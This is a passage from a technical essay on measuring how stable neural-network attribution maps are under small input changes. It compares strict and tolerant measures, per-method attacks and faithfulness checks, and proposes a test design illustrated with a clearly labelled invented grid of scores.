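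$$\text{LENS recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

For rank correlation, they first replace each score with the average over its square. If the other 22 pixels score zero, the results for $w = 1$ are:

| Measure | Moved one column | Moved three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 intersection | 0 | 0 |
| LENS recall and precision | 1 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau (allowing for ties) | −0.14 | −0.14 |
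| Kendall's tau after averaging | 0.26 | −0.75 |

Only the LENS measures distinguish the small shift from the large one. On real images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Kamath and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients on ordinary networks and found a top-100 intersection of about 40%, but LENS precision above 90% with a tolerance of one pixel.

The choice of measure can even reverse a conclusion about training. They added random noise to ImageNet photographs and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The last column adds a rule that spreads the top pixels out, by choosing the highest-scored pixel, excluding its neighbours, and repeating. Each cell gives the score for ordinary training, then for adversarial training:

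| Attribution method | Top-k intersection | Tolerance of 3 pixels | Tolerance of 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 38% → 17% | 79% → 72% | 83% → 80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% → 19% | 71% → 73% | 84% → 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% → 56% | 76% → 97% | 85% → 90% |

Adversarial training made Integrated Gradients less stable by top-k intersection but slightly more stable by both tolerant measures. Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps on small datasets but not on large ones. That conclusion fits the results for two of the three methods, but DeepLIFT became much more stable on ImageNet by every measure.

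Tolerance also makes unrelated maps look similar. In the 5-by-5 example, the squares around the original line cover 15 of the 25 pixels, so a random pixel has a 60% chance of counting as a match, compared with 12% under the strict measure. If the top 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over a 227-by-227 photograph, a tolerance of 3 pixels would give two unrelated maps a score of about 62%. The top pixels in real maps cluster, which lowers this score, but spreading them out raises it. In one attacked flower photograph, the top-1,000 intersection was 14%, while LENS recall with spread-out pixels and a tolerance of 2 was 95%. Two unrelated maps could score nearly as high, because the 1,000 squares have a combined area of 25,000 pixels and the photograph has only 16,384.

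Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted every answer as agreeing with the tolerant measure unless the person preferred the original map, even if the person said the two maps were different. The survey therefore only weakly supports treating the maps as the same.

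A good test would report both a strict and a tolerant measure, each alongside its score for maps of two unrelated images. The tolerant measure makes sense only for images, because neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated.

### An attack for each attribution method

An attack aimed at one method can miss another method's weakness. In the earlier two-feature model where occlusion failed, the input gradient is constant near the data, so an attack on the gradient returns the original input and occlusion would look perfectly stable.

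Published evidence on whether attacks carry over is mixed. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) used images altered to change the prediction while keeping the map close to the original, and found that they seemed to transfer poorly between attribution methods. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that attacks do transfer. Its researchers could not produce a successful targeted attack on their own method, RelEx, so they tested it with images altered to disturb other methods. RelEx scored close to 1, but it would also have done so if attacks made for other methods didn't work on it.

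Writing a new attack can be difficult. The longer version of the LENS paper, *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023), describes an attempt to aim the top-k attack at LENS precision instead. The new attack was weaker than the old one, even when measured by LENS precision. High LENS scores may therefore partly reflect the lack of a good attack on that measure.

For perturbation-based methods, a direct attack is easier than it may seem. Once the random masks are fixed, each LIME or KernelSHAP score is a weighted sum of the network's outputs on masked copies:

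$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_m c_{im}\, f(x_m), \qquad \nabla \phi_i(x) = \sum_m c_{im}\, \nabla f(x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the copy with mask $m$, the weights $c_{im}$ depend only on the masks, and $\nabla f(x_m)$ is taken with respect to the original input, so it is zero for masked features. The search needs no second derivatives, so the kinks in ReLU cause fewer problems. The final map should use new masks, since otherwise the attack may work only on the particular masks used in the search.

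Random changes are useful for checking an attack but are a poor replacement for one. *FRInGe* (2026) estimates max-sensitivity from 10 random changes per image and acknowledges that this isn't a worst-case bound. If a map is sensitive to only one direction in the space of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the largest effect among ten random changes will typically be about 3% of the effect of an equally large change in that direction. The fairest score for a method is the lowest one that any permitted change produces, whether from the method's own attack, an attack on another method or random noise.

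### Attack settings and starting weights

Ivankay and colleagues found that the strength of an attack depends on the Softplus parameter $\beta$. The best value may differ between networks, so a test that uses a single $\beta$ could favour one training method by accident. Running the attack with several values and keeping the lowest stability for each input reduces that risk.

Copying scores from other papers is also risky because attack settings differ. For Integrated Gradients on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Ivankay and colleagues measured a top-100 intersection of 17%, while Singh and colleagues had measured 40%. On traffic signs, they measured 39% and 69% respectively. The FAR paper's comparison still uses ART scores from Singh and colleagues for both datasets, so ART's lead over AAT on CIFAR-10, 93% to 86%, may partly come from an easier test.

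Their experiment with seven kinds of starting weights shows how misleading a single training run can be. These are the top-50 intersections for the input gradient on MNIST, in percent:

| Starting weights | Ordinary | Adversarial | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 23 | 35 | 39 |
| Custom | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Uniform | 18 | 40 | 33 |
| He, uniform | 13 | 12 | 38 |
| He, normal | 10 | 11 | 36 |
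| Glorot, uniform | 27 | 21 | 38 |
| Glorot, normal | 26 | 37 | 39 |

AAT uses Integrated Gradients in training, so its gain when measured with the input gradient is transfer. It beat ordinary training every time, by 11 to 26 points. But compared with adversarial training, its results ranged from 26 points better to 7 points worse. Someone who tried only uniform starting weights would conclude that AAT transfers worse than adversarial training, while someone who tried only He weights would see a large advantage.

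The adversarial scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across these different ways of drawing the starting weights. With that much variation, an average over five networks would have a standard error of about 5 points. Scores from repeated draws of the same kind may vary less.

### Which inputs count as nearby?

Most attacks require only that the label stays the same, so the class score can fall, for example from 12 to 3, as long as no other class overtakes it. The Integrated Gradients map then has to change because of completeness.

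Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore also limit the change in the class score. With $F_y$ for the predicted class's score before the softmax, an input $\tilde x$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

They train a small generative network for each image to produce such inputs. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original map and the maps of these inputs.

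Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and barely trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 84% accuracy, and fourth on the barely trained one, which had 57%. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the attribution method and not the network.

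That aim differs from testing transfer, which keeps the attribution method the same and measures how training changes the result. The constant ranking may also have a simpler cause. As defined, OSR doesn't rescale the maps, so a method that always produces small scores will look stable on any network. The printed training loss for the generative network also penalises a fall in the class score of less than $\delta$, although the definition requires a change of at most $\delta$. The paper does report that the generated images stayed within the limit.

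Their condition on the output is still worth adding to an attack. The limit $\delta$ should depend on how widely each network's class scores vary, since a network with smaller outputs would otherwise meet the condition too easily. Relative output stability, which divides by the change in the output, is less suitable because training can alter that change. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes two related measures. Relative representation stability divides by the change in the internal activations and has the same problem, while relative input stability divides by the change in the input and avoids it.

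### Ruling out empty stability

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. More recent scores have the same problem. For example, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a stability score that reaches its maximum of 1 when the attribution map doesn't change, so a constant map would score 1. The paper adds separate tests, such as how a method handles redundant features. A claim of transfer likewise needs a faithfulness check for every attribution method on which it reports a gain.

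Infidelity penalizes a constant map. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), and one of the two features is removed with equal probability. The correct map, (2, 1), has an infidelity of 0. The constant map (1, 1) has an infidelity of 0.5, because it is off by 1 for the first feature and correct for the second. An all-zero map has an infidelity of 2.5. Halving both the network's outputs and the maps would divide these scores by four, so it helps to divide each score by that of the all-zero map, which gives 0.2 for (1, 1) at either scale.

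Which method has the lowest infidelity depends on how the features are altered. Yeh and colleagues prove that the input gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to single features. For removing whole features one at a time, the best map is equivalent to occlusion, and for a particular distribution over subsets of features, it is equivalent to the Shapley values. Comparing Integrated Gradients with occlusion on one version of infidelity may therefore only show which method fits that version. Comparing the same method before and after stability training is safer.

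A constant map doesn't rank pixels, so it can do no better than a random order in insertion and deletion tests. These tests don't detect errors in the size of the scores. They also use masked images unlike those in ordinary training, so a network's output may change because the image is unusual as well as because evidence is missing. Stability training can also make a network less sensitive to masking in general, which changes the result for every map. Subtracting the result for a random order on the same network removes most of this effect.

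The earlier parameter randomisation test also rules out a constant map, but a map that changes with the weights can still be wrong. ART's maps could show little more than the image's brightness and still pass, because the gradient would no longer resemble the image once the weights were random. Tests of ART should also measure how closely each map matches the image.

The junk-feature test that Schwarzschild and colleagues used on tables doesn't detect errors in how an explanation ranks the real columns. It can also penalize a faithful explanation, because an overfitted network may actually use a random column. More generally, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) warns that results on data with known correct explanations don't necessarily carry over to real data.

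Faithfulness and stability don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate averaging of a map over nearby inputs can improve both, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) says that adversarial training can too. But too much averaging can make a map much less faithful. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness.

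### How much depends on the measure?

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built a benchmark called LATEC that applies 17 attribution methods and 20 measures to images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds. Six of the measures concern stability. These are the ranks of four methods on images, where 1 is the most stable of 17:

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | GradSHAP | Occlusion | LIME |
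|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 1 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Continuity | 13 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative input stability | 11 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| Relative output stability | 12 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Relative representation stability | 12 | 1 | 8 | 17 |

Integrated Gradients is the most stable method by two measures and among the less stable by the other four, so someone could truthfully report either result. Averaging the six ranks doesn't fully solve this, because half of the average comes from the three relative measures, which all divide a change in the map by another quantity and nearly always agree.

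Klein and colleagues also tested whether different measures of the same criterion (faithfulness, stability or simplicity) agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. The measures did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and GradSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM).

Rankings of attribution methods carried over fairly well between datasets and architectures of the same kind. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks differed between architectures, and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose rank differed between convolutional networks and transformers. Rankings changed much more between images and 3D data. The benchmark doesn't include stability-trained networks, so these results concern the choice of attribution method, but they suggest that a transfer test should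 include Grad-CAM on more than one architecture and use stability measures from different families.

### A design for the test

The basic design is a grid with one row for each way of training and one column for each attribution method. The rows include an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, because a gain that adversarial training also produces doesn't depend on the attribution method used in stability training. At least two networks should be trained for stability with different attribution methods, preferably one based on gradients and one on perturbations, to test whether transfer works in both directions.

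The networks also need similar accuracy. Otherwise, a network like the ResNet-50 with a sensitivity of 0.00 and 10% accuracy would score best. One can adjust the strength of each training method until the networks' accuracies are within, say, two percentage points of each other, and compare maps only for inputs that they all classify correctly.

Researchers should keep at least one attribution method out of both training and the choice of settings. If they try ten penalty weights and keep the one that gives the most stable KernelSHAP maps, KernelSHAP no longer provides an independent test. They should choose the weight using the attribution method in the training objective, then test stability once with the held-out method.

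Here is an **invented** grid for one image dataset and one architecture. The scores are top-100 intersections in percent, averaged over five training runs, with a separate attack for each attribution method. The assumed standard error of each average is about 2 points.

| Training (invented data) | Accuracy | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 40 | 70 | 45 |
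| Adversarial | 86 | 65 | 76 | 52 |
| Trained for Integrated Gradients | 87 | 85 | 77 | 53 |
| Trained for occlusion | 87 | 55 | 90 | 60 |
| Two runs on the same unaltered input | – | 100 | 100 | 65 |

The scores of 85 and 90 show that each objective works for the method it uses, but they aren't evidence of transfer. Training for Integrated Gradients raises the occlusion score from 70 to 77. That gain isn't evidence of transfer either, because adversarial training reaches 76 and the one-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

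KernelSHAP's random masks limit its score to about 65 on all four networks, so the ordinary network can gain only 20 points, not 55. Training for Integrated Gradients gains 8 of those 20 points (40%), adversarial training gains 35%, and training for occlusion gains 75%. In this grid, the benefit of occlusion training carries over to KernelSHAP, which also masks features, but it doesn't carry over well to Integrated Gradients, where adversarial training does better.

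A faithfulness check could still overturn that result. Suppose that on the ordinary network, removing KernelSHAP's top pixels lowers the class probability by 0.30 more than removing random pixels, but on the occlusion-trained network by only 0.05 more. The steadier map would then identify important pixels hardly better than chance, and the gain from 45 to 60 would help a user little.

Each further architecture or kind of data needs its own grid. For tables, the attack should change categories only to other valid categories, and the top-k scores should be compared with chance because tables have so few columns. With four ways of training, five runs, two architectures and three kinds of data, the full design takes 120 networks. This is feasible with small networks, but ImageNet might require fewer architectures. Cutting the number of runs would be riskier, given how much the results on MNIST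 varied with the starting weights.
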